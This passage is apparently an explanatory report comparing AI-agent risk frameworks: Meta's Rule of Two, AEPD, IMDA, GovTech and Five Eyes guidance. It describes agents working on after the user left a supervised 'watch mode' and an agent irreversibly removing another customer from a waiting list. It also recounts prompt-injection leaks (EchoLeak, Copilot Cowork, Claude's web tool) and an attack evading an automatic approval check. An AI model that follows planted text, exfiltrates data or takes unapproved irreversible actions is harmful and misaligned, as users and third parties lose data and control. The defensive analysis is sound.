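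Meta modelled its rule partly on the trifecta and partly on a rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, programmers should combine no more than two of the following: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In an unsafe language, such as C++, a mistake can corrupt the computer's memory and may let an attacker take over the program. According to Willison (2025), the rule in *Chromium Docs* dates from 2019. Chrome's security team generally refuses new features that combine all three.

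Browser developers can follow the rule without losing features by rewriting a component in a safe language, as Chromium did with the code that reads a common data format. No equivalent "safe" language model exists, so agent developers usually have to remove something users might want. Even with the option to rewrite, Chromium contains code that breaks the rule, and its security team admits that insisting on the rule keeps developers from shipping some features.

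### What each pair costs an email assistant

Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, reads the existing inbox for context and sends replies. Email-Bot has all three properties, so a spam email could make it collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Meta offers three ways to prevent this. The last two columns of the table add to Meta's account.

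| Property removed | How Meta would remove it | What the user gives up | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Email-Bot reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from anyone new, including customers and job applicants | Anything Email-Bot can do, if an attacker takes over a trusted sender's account |
| Sensitive access | Email-Bot works without private data or important systems, for instance in a test environment | Help with the real inbox | Little that matters to the user |
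| Free action and communication | Email-Bot sends new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Unattended replies to new contacts | Falsify a summary, alter a draft or mislead a trusted colleague |

An email assistant needs access to the inbox, and few offices can ignore mail from strangers, so for most of them the realistic choice is to restrict what the assistant sends. Meta's description of that choice understates how much it limits the assistant. Deleting a message or accepting a meeting also changes state, so a strict reading of the rule would require approval for those actions too.

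Restrictions on sending can also leave gaps, even when the recipient is trusted. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports that in May 2026 Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain images that loaded from outside sites when the user opened them, which could leak private data.

Meta's hypothetical travel assistant keeps access to its user's private details and the web. It asks before booking anything and opens only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has composed itself. Anthropic had placed a similar limit on the web tool in its Claude chat assistant, which can also draw on memories of past conversations. In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that a hostile web page could still extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then further restricted which addresses the tool may open.

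An assessor who looked only at the intended limits would have counted two properties in each of these products. Copilot would also have passed before EchoLeak, since it had no tool for sending email. A reliable count requires a complete list of the software's capabilities, including any its designers did not intend.

### Spain's "rule of 2"

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has also adopted the rule. Its February 2026 guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, presents the "rule of 2" as a way to set "a minimum threshold of guarantees that must never be crossed" and cites Meta's post as a source.

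The AEPD's example is an agent that replies to email automatically. The agent receives mail with no guarantee that it is free of attacks, can read sensitive information without restriction and can then act without anyone's approval. The AEPD calls this "an agent configuration that should not be allowed". It accepts three alternatives:

- If outside text can lead the agent to sensitive information, the organisation must prevent "any automatic action without human supervision" that has an effect inside or outside it.
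- If the agent can reach sensitive information and act automatically, the organisation must have guarantees of the integrity and security of the information involved.
- If outside text can trigger automatic actions, the agent must have no access to sensitive information or personal data.

The AEPD's examples of automatic actions include changing the agent's long-term memory and copying sensitive information to another store within the organisation. An agent can therefore break the rule without contacting anyone outside the organisation. The rule also mentions personal data, and almost any working mailbox contains names and addresses. An agent that answers strangers' email from one therefore needs supervision even if the mailbox holds nothing secret.

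The guidance creates no new law, but the AEPD enforces the GDPR in Spain, and a company that ignored the rule might struggle to show that its security was appropriate to the risk. Under the EU AI Act, the same email agent would usually be subject only to transparency duties. A company could correctly classify the agent as not high-risk and still run it in a configuration that its data protection regulator says it should not allow.

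The AEPD calls the rule "a general rule of minimum" and lists other questions a company must answer even if it satisfies the rule, such as whether the information behind a decision about someone is accurate and whether the agent sees more personal data than it needs.

### Dropping to the author's privileges

Counting rules treat all untrusted text alike, no matter who wrote it. In the NCSC's warning about prompt injection, David C cites the principle that while a model is working on someone's text, it should have no more access than that person does. The principle comes from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

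A stranger who emails an employee can't search the employee's mailbox or open the company's files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either while it handles that email. If a colleague wrote the email, the assistant could keep whatever access the colleague has. If the assistant is reading text from several people, it could do only what every one of them is allowed to do. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, in which a customer's request carried only the customer's permission.

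The principle covers harmful actions as well as theft, and the assessor doesn't have to decide which pairs of properties are acceptable. But it is strict enough to block ordinary tasks. A customer who emails a question about an order has no right to open the company's order system, so an assistant that has read the email could not look up the answer. The company would need a person to step in, or a design such as CaMeL, in which the model that plans the work never reads the email. The software would also need to identify who wrote each piece of text, and an email address is weak evidence of that.

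### Damage from a permitted pair

When Meta first published its rule, its diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison, who otherwise liked the rule, objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access includes access to any system that matters for the user's security, so an agent without it can act only where little is at stake, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

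Ayzenberg's reply saves the rule but makes it depend heavily on what counts as "sensitive". California's short form treats scheduling social media posts as a low-risk use. A tool that reads web pages and publishes posts may hold nothing confidential, so an official could count only two of the three properties and let it run. But a false announcement from a government account could cause real harm, which suggests that the account is a sensitive system and that the tool has all three properties.

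Neither rule would flag Gibney's email summariser, because it reads untrusted content but can't send or change anything. It still produced false summaries, and the phishing email that Barracuda described in October 2026 was an attempt to mislead employees in the same way. Lockdown Mode has the same limitation. OpenAI's help page warns that planted text "could still affect the behavior or accuracy of a response" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI Help*).

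Meta admits that its rule doesn't address misinformation in an agent's answers, which it classes among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection. That ranking is reasonable for a summary of a restaurant review but doubtful for a summary of an invoice, because the employee who reads the invoice summary has the access that the tool lacks. No rule about the tool's access can remove this danger, so someone has to check important details against the original message.

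### Senders who stop being trustworthy

In *AI Systems Have Porous Boundaries*, Rebholz (2025) criticises the version of Email-Bot that reads mail only from trustworthy senders. Criminals often take over real email accounts and write to the owner's contacts. Email-Bot would then read a hostile message while it has full access to the inbox and full power to send. A trusted sender can also innocently forward a stranger's email.

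Chromium sets a much higher standard for trusting a source. The browser must have cryptographic proof that the data came from a business its developers trust, which for Chrome usually means another part of Google's parent company. Among Meta's examples, an internal coding agent comes closer to this standard than Email-Bot, because the agent filters everything it reads by author.

The list of approved senders in Meta's example does make attacks harder, because an outsider must first break into an approved sender's account. But attacks remain possible, so an assistant that reads email from a friend should still count as reading untrusted content.

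### Supervision that becomes routine

A tool with all three properties complies with Meta's rule if a person supervises it, so a company could satisfy the rule by adding an approval button. Rebholz objects that this shifts the burden to users. Meta warns that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and most testers in Anthropic's study of coding approvals did much the same.

Other forms of supervision have problems too. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a "watch mode" that is supposed to make the user keep the tab open while the agent works on a sensitive site. When Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site in October 2025, the agent kept working on both after Willison switched to another application.

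Defenders of supervision can answer that software could supervise in place of a person. Meta is researching agents that oversee other agents, and Anthropic's automatic check in Claude Code did far better than the human testers. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the check. One Anthropic employee suggested the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

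Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past the automatic check about 80% of the time, as Willison recounts. The model in Rehberger's attack did not follow planted instructions in the usual way, so the result doesn't contradict the test by Trajectory Labs, but it does show that the check could miss a different kind of attack. An automatic check may well be better than a tired person, but it can make mistakes, whereas an attacker can't get an assistant to send data if it has no way to send any.

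*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating human approval as one more fallible step in an agent's work, and deciding when to ask for it and what information the person needs. The AEPD adds a legal reason not to rely too heavily on human approval, listing the shift of all responsibility to a human supervisor as a threat because an organisation may blame that person for a failure that began with the system's design. In a risk rating, a supervised tool with all three properties should still count as having all three.

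### Assistants that need all three

Much of an assistant's appeal comes from combining properties that these rules would keep apart. *Escaping the Trifecta* (Duffield, 2026) describes an agent that starts work whenever someone escalates a bug report. Finding the cause of such a bug is hard without data from the live system, and fixing one that involves outside services is hard without searching the web. Meta concedes that some popular uses will not fit its rule easily, such as background agents for which asking for approval would be disruptive.

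Companies may already be ignoring the rule on a large scale. DTEX's *98% of AI Agents Are Living in the Lethal Trifecta* (2026) gives an extreme estimate in its title. The estimate is weak evidence of the exact share, because DTEX sells protection against insider risk and the figure depends on how DTEX defines an agent and each property.

Developers can often split a job that needs all three properties between agents. One agent could search the web for a known fault without seeing company data, and another could examine the live system without web access. The risk returns if the web agent passes on its findings as free text, because that text can carry hostile instructions, as it did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests of agent teams. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* also points out that two agents can each stay within their permissions but break a rule together. Assessors should therefore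 count the properties of the whole workflow, including what each agent passes to the next.

Chromium's developers face the same problem with files from the web, and one of their solutions also applies to AI agents. A program with few privileges opens the hostile file and passes on only a very simple version of it, such as the raw pixels of a picture. An agent that reads strangers' email could similarly return only a date or a category. The value might be false, but it would have no room for an instruction. This works much better for a tool that sorts invoices than for one that has to understand a long complaint.

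### Whether following the rules reduces incidents

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing incidents at organisations that follow these rules with incidents elsewhere. Such a study would be difficult now because so few victims of indirect prompt injection are publicly known that even a perfect rule might produce no visible drop in incidents. Meta bases its claim that following its framework "deterministically" reduces the severity of risks on logic and has not measured the effect.

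The reported exploits fit the rules, but this is weaker support than it seems. Each of the Copilot leaks involved private data, a stranger's text and a way to send the data out, but any theft of private data through planted text must involve all three. The fit therefore doesn't show that following the trifecta rule has helped any company.

Chromium had figures showing that its rule addressed the right problem. As of March 2019, about 125 of the browser's 130 publicly listed critical bugs clearly came from memory corruption, which a memory-safe language prevents. Those figures don't show how many bugs the rule later prevented, and Meta published no comparable count for agents.

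*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) reports the closest experiment, which tested the related idea of least privilege. It compared a single agent that writes medical reports with a redesign based on that principle, using five models and 500 attack trials. The redesign stopped attacks that needed a capability it withheld. Attacks through retrieved reference documents succeeded 10% of the time, down from 31%, and attacks through data fields 25%, down from 42%. Two added checks, one of them a text filter, accounted for at most 12 of the 43 trials that the redesign fixed, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the design.

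Many of the attacks on the medical system still worked because a model can follow planted text while doing its legitimate job, and it needs no extra access to write a false conclusion in a report. The paper therefore recommends checking clinical conclusions by a method that doesn't use a language model. The experiment still supports the logic of withholding access, as does *Bounded Agents*, in which every attempted data theft failed even though the attacker controlled the model. Neither experiment measures how often companies would correctly identify all of a tool's access, and Claude's web tool and Copilot Cowork both leaked data through routes their makers had left open.

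## Risk frameworks that score capability and exposure, compared on the same tools

Meta's Rule of Two counts the kinds of access a tool has but ignores its purpose, so a tool that ranks job applicants can satisfy the rule and still rank them unfairly. The EU AI Act considers a tool's purpose but ignores its access. Two frameworks from Singapore's government consider both.

### Singapore's framework for agents

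The newer of the two, the Infocomm Media Development Authority's (IMDA) *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is a guide for organisations that use AI agents. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched it on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, a government agency, published the current version in May and updated it in June, after hearing from more than 60 companies.

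IMDA's framework asks organisations to estimate how much harm an agent could do and how likely that harm is. It lists factors for each estimate and illustrates them with pairs of examples. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that the framework does not sort systems into tiers like those of the EU AI Act.

| Factor | What it affects | Lower-risk example | Higher-risk example |
|---|---|---|---|
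| Domain and use case | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Customers' personal data |
| Access to external systems | Impact and likelihood | An internal knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | The web, or outside services that receive data |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reading a database | Changing a database |
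| Reversibility | Impact | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the organisation |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Extracting action points from a transcript | Applying a nuanced policy on sharing data |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | An agent built in-house | A vendor's agent with limited transparency |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working through a sequence | Several agents handing work to one another |

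Purpose is one of nine factors, so an agent with a harmless job can still be rated risky. Access to external systems affects both estimates because it covers capability and exposure.

The exposure factor has a gap, though. IMDA tells organisations to consider who maintains the systems an agent reads. A company may maintain its own mail system, but strangers write much of the email in it. An assessor could therefore classify a mailbox as internal and miss the route that EchoLeak used. IMDA also recommends taint tracing, a more thorough method that maps every path untrusted data can take through a system. Taint tracing should reveal the stranger's email, but it takes more work and skill than answering a question on a form.

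One company in IMDA's case studies did adjust for exposure. Stability Solutions, which makes software for recording where data came from, runs 26 internal agents with access to as much company information as possible. It judged its first agent for outsiders to be riskier, so it gave that agent a specially selected set of data and had employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent received them. However, the company based this distinction on whether an agent's users were internal or external. An internal assistant that reads outside email would therefore count as lower-risk, even though strangers can write to it.

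IMDA gives no weights or cut-off scores, so each organisation must decide how the factors combine. The software company Dayos, which uses an agent to handle its staff's IT requests, scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles the lowest tier, about 60% of requests, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for the next 30% and does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

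Dayos rates actions instead of whole tools, so it can automate routine work without trusting the agent with everything. But none of its three questions concerns who could have written the request, and its lowest tier includes password resets. If an impostor requests a reset, an engineer can reset the password again but can't undo whatever the impostor read in the meantime.

Singapore may revise its approach again. In October 2026 a senior minister of state said the government was reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that the government is also considering stronger safeguards for high-risk uses. Those safeguards could give purpose more weight.

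### GovTech's links from capabilities to controls

GovTech Singapore, the agency that develops the government's digital services, has a more detailed method. It first appeared in mid-2025 on the agency's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* website. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) set it out in full that December.

Khoo and colleagues define a capability as an action a system can take on its own with its tools and resources. They list 13, including searching the internet, running code, managing files and data, making business transactions and sending official communications. They list capabilities rather than tools because many products do the same thing, and a single connector may allow several actions. Approving a GitHub connector, for example, may let an agent change code as well as read it.

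The assessor records which capabilities a system has. A register lists the risks that come with each capability, plus baseline risks that apply to every agent. The assessor scores each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, and drops any risk that falls below the organisation's threshold on either scale. The register also lists controls for the risks that remain. The impact score depends partly on the sensitivity of the data and partly on the tool's purpose, since Khoo and colleagues consider hiring more consequential than office productivity.

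The main worked example is a research assistant that searches the web and writes reports. The assessment starts with 38 risks, ten of which meet the thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Those ten require 17 controls. Prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, because researchers have demonstrated such attacks and an attacker needs no access to the system. A use-based rating would probably put the same assistant in a low tier.

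The result depends heavily on how the assessor judges likelihood. Someone who looked only at the very few publicly known victims might give prompt injection a 2 for likelihood. It would then drop out of the assessment even with a 5 for impact, because a risk has to meet both thresholds. This is a serious weakness when assessing attacks that are still rare.

An assessor can also overestimate a defence. In the worked example, hostile text in the system's instructions gets a likelihood of 1 because special markers separate the user's text from the developer's. In the AgentDojo study, marking outside text in a similar way gave only modest protection.

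The first step can also go wrong. GovTech Singapore's 2025 table *Capability Risks* lists prompt injection under several capabilities, including internet access, computer use, and file and data management (where it cites EchoLeak), but not under natural language communication. An assessor who thinks of an email summariser as a tool that reads and writes prose might tick only natural language communication, and would then find no prompt injection risk in the table.

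For injection through websites, Khoo and colleagues recommend filters that detect attacks, cleaning web content before it enters the prompt, and using a structured search service instead of copying whole pages. These controls should stop some attacks, but they don't limit what a misled model can do. The register lists minimum permissions as a control for a separate risk, which an assessor may already have dropped.

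Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically. Their examples are also hard to reproduce. The second example lists 48 applicable risks for an app-building tool, but the paper's register contains only 46, so the figures probably come from a different version. The evidence for IMDA's framework is no stronger, since its case studies mostly describe companies' own practices. Dayos, for instance, reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate for its agent.

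### What "low-risk" means in the Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from across the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

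The agencies do not define "low-risk". The phrase seems to describe a task's purpose, and many companies would say that summarising email is low-risk. A company that reads it this way could connect a summariser to every mailbox it has.

The rest of the guidance makes this reading hard to defend. The agencies write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". Their examples of excessive permissions involve ordinary office tools: a calendar bot that can see all meeting data and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also warn that a phishing email could cause an agent that monitors email to download malware.

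In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only at deployment. An attacker takes over a "low-risk tool" connected to the agent, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The connection to the agent made the tool dangerous, even if it was low-risk by itself.

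The most sensible interpretation is that both the task and the access must be modest. The agencies also recommend mechanisms to stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones on its own. These mechanisms would be unnecessary if the approved task alone determined the risk.

The wording can still mislead people who read only the short advice. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This followed an incident in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted, and could not reverse the removal. The user may well have thought the request was low-risk.

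In November, Singapore's authorities warned the public about personal AI agents and put access first. They told people not to give an agent the broad access to information that they might give a human assistant, according to CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* (2026). People can follow this advice without deciding which tasks are low-risk.

### Three tools under three schemes

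The table applies each scheme's published criteria to three imaginary tools. The first is an email summariser that has access to its user's mailbox and can load outside links. The second is a notes tool that summarises transcripts of internal meetings, which staff paste in, and reads nothing else. The third is a CV screener that reads applicants' files and returns a score to a recruiter. Singapore's framework has no overall score, so the ratings in the last column are a judgement based on its factors.

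| Tool | EU AI Act | Rule of Two | Singapore's factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email summariser | Not high-risk, because summarising email is not a listed use | Three properties, so it needs supervision: strangers write to it, the mailbox is private, and loading a link can send data out | High: the purpose tolerates some errors, but the tool reads sensitive data and strangers' text, contacts outside systems, and could cause a leak that nobody can undo |
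| Notes tool | Not high-risk, because summarising meetings is not a listed use | At most one property, so it can run unsupervised: the transcript may be confidential, but no outsider writes it and the tool cannot send or change anything | Low: the purpose tolerates some errors, the task is simple, and the tool has no outside systems and takes no actions |
| CV screener | High-risk, because recruitment is a listed use | Two properties, so it can run unsupervised: applicants write the files, which contain personal data, but the tool only returns a score | High: a wrong score can cost someone a job, the files contain personal data, and outsiders write them |

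The EU AI Act treats the two summarisers alike, although the email summariser is much easier to attack. Any stranger can send it instructions, and it could leak private mail by loading a link, much as Copilot did in EchoLeak. An outsider could misdirect the notes tool only by getting instructions into an internal transcript, and even then the tool could not send anything out.

The Rule of Two distinguishes between the summarisers but lets the CV screener run unsupervised. IMDA's case study of X0PA, which sells recruitment software, describes failures that can occur without an attacker: X0PA's agents may misinterpret unusual career paths, and their evaluations may be less reliable for candidates with little recorded history. X0PA therefore leaves shortlisting and final selection to people and trains them to recognise these problems. A company that relied on the Rule of Two alone would have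 no reason to do this. That would be the company's fault, because Meta offers the rule as protection against prompt injection, not as a test of fairness.

Small changes to the tools would alter some of these ratings. If the CV screener automatically rejected applicants with low scores, it would arguably be able to change things, which would give it all three properties. If staff pasted a customer call transcript into the notes tool, the tool would be reading untrusted content, though it still couldn't send anything. If the email summariser's vendor blocked outside links and left no other way to send data, the summariser would have two properties, but it could still give its user a false invoice total. None of these changes would affect the tools' tiers under the EU AI Act.

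Singapore's factors give the most sensible ratings for all three tools, but only if the assessor doesn't let a low score on one factor cancel out a high score on another. An assessor who averaged the factors could rate the email summariser as medium because its job is harmless and it only reads mail. IMDA lets each organisation decide how to combine the factors.

### Taking the higher of two ratings

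An organisation could avoid both errors by rating each tool separately for its use and its access, then applying the higher rating. The version here is only an illustration, with three levels for each rating.

The use rating covers harm from ordinary mistakes. It is 3 for purposes such as recruitment or credit, where a mistake could seriously affect someone's life. It is 2 where a mistake would probably cost money or mislead the public, and 1 for everything else.

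The assessor sets the access rating by assuming that the model follows every instruction in a stranger's text. A tool gets a 3 if that text could make it leak sensitive data or take a harmful action, and a 2 if the text could only make it give a false answer. A tool with broad powers that reads no outside text also gets a 2, because agents can do damage without an attacker. All other tools get a 1.

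If *U* is the use rating and *A* the access rating, the overall rating is max(*U*, *A*).

| Tool | Use | Access | Overall | Average, for comparison | Review needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email summariser | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Full security review |
| Notes tool | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Short form |
| CV screener | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Full legal and fairness review, shorter security check |

Averaging would lower the email summariser's rating to 2 because its purpose is harmless, but a leak would be just as serious. California's form already takes the highest of several ratings. A scheme like this would supplement the EU's legal tiers, since a company can't avoid its duties for a CV screener by rating the tool lower itself.

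The organisation should record both ratings, because the overall figure doesn't show which kind of review a tool needs. The email summariser and the CV screener both score 3 overall, but the summariser mainly needs review by a security engineer, while the screener mainly needs review by someone who understands employment law and discrimination.

A company can often lower an access rating by changing the tool. The email summariser would drop from 3 to 2 if its software blocked outside links and it had no other way to send data out. The use rating is harder to lower, because a CV screener affects people's careers however little access it has.

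The ratings also have to be updated when the tool changes. Suppose the notes tool gains a calendar connector so that it can include invitations in its summaries, and later gains permission to email the minutes. Its purpose hasn't changed, so its use rating is still 1. But outsiders can now reach it through invitations, and it can send confidential text to anyone, so its access rating rises to 3. Under this scheme, the new connector would trigger a review before anyone switched it on.

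IMDA similarly advises organisations to define in advance which changes will trigger a review, including changes to an agent's tools or model. Minor edits to a prompt can get a light review, while a new model or greater autonomy may need a full one. This is better than what happens in the Five Eyes guidance's procurement scenario, where the organisation never checks the agent's permissions again.

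A review is much more reliable if new connections stay off until someone approves them. When GovTech gave its staff coding agents in October 2025, it did not allow connectors based on the Model Context Protocol. It spent the first phase setting up logging and a way for developers to use approved connectors, and planned to begin with the one for Figma, a design program. By default, the drug company MSD restricts an agent built into a vendor's software to that vendor's own system. These defaults should keep a vendor's update from connecting an assistant to another system before the company has considered the risk.

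### Reviewer time, over-rating and incomplete inventories

Detailed ratings take a lot of reviewers' time. A company with 50 tools like the research assistant in GovTech's example would have to score 1,900 risks for both impact and likelihood. Reviewers could reuse many of the baseline scores, which would leave fewer decisions to make, but a small team might still struggle.

A quicker method is to ask about a tool's purpose and the three Rule of Two properties first, and assess it in detail only if the answers raise concerns. MSD uses a similar approach for its 75,000 employees. It sorts agents into five levels based on factors such as their permissions, data and how closely people oversee them. Lower-level agents go through a light process, while higher-level ones may need testing and a review by the company's technical architects. With any quick first check, a wrong answer can keep a dangerous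 tool out of the detailed assessment.

Taking the higher of two ratings also gives many tools a high rating. Almost any assistant connected to a working mailbox reads strangers' text and private data, and many can send something out. If most of a company's assistants are rated 3, the rating no longer helps reviewers decide which to examine first. They may start to approve tools as routinely as the testers in Anthropic's study approved commands. Within the top level, reviewers could start with the tools that would do the most harm if compromised, such as the AI assistant a finance director uses.

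Employees may also turn to unapproved tools, which nobody will have rated, if approval takes too long. GovTech had to consider how much inconvenience its developers would accept. It simplified its rules for connectors by no longer requiring complex set-ups on developers' own machines. Instead, it relied on the sandboxes in the coding tools and a gateway managed by an outside company, which left it more dependent on its vendors' protections.

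An access rating depends on an accurate list of what a tool can read and do. IMDA warns that outside vendors' agents can be difficult to observe, and advises organisations to ask for disclosures of the agents' capabilities and logs of their actions. Even an honest vendor can omit a capability, such as the image loading that EchoLeak exploited.

Testing can find some of the missing capabilities. In a trial by Google and Singaporean government agencies, an agent assigned to test other chatbots sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses when a malicious chatbot told it to. The testers might not have learned this from a description of the agent's job. In October 2026 Singapore launched a starter kit for testing agents, which checks the tools they use, the data they access and the decisions they make (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*).

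A company may not know how many agents it has. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, comparing it regularly with the agents actually running, and denying access to any not listed. This works for agents that have their own identity on the company's systems, but it does not catch an employee who pastes a customer's email into a personal chatbot account or starts using an approved notes tool for calls with outsiders.

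Assessors who assume a tool has any access they can't rule out will avoid some dangerous mistakes but over-rate more tools. The extra review is usually justified for a tool connected to a mailbox, because a missed capability could expose the whole mailbox, while an unnecessary review causes a delay. A short form and occasional checks of the tool's answers are probably enough if it handles only public text and can't publish anything.
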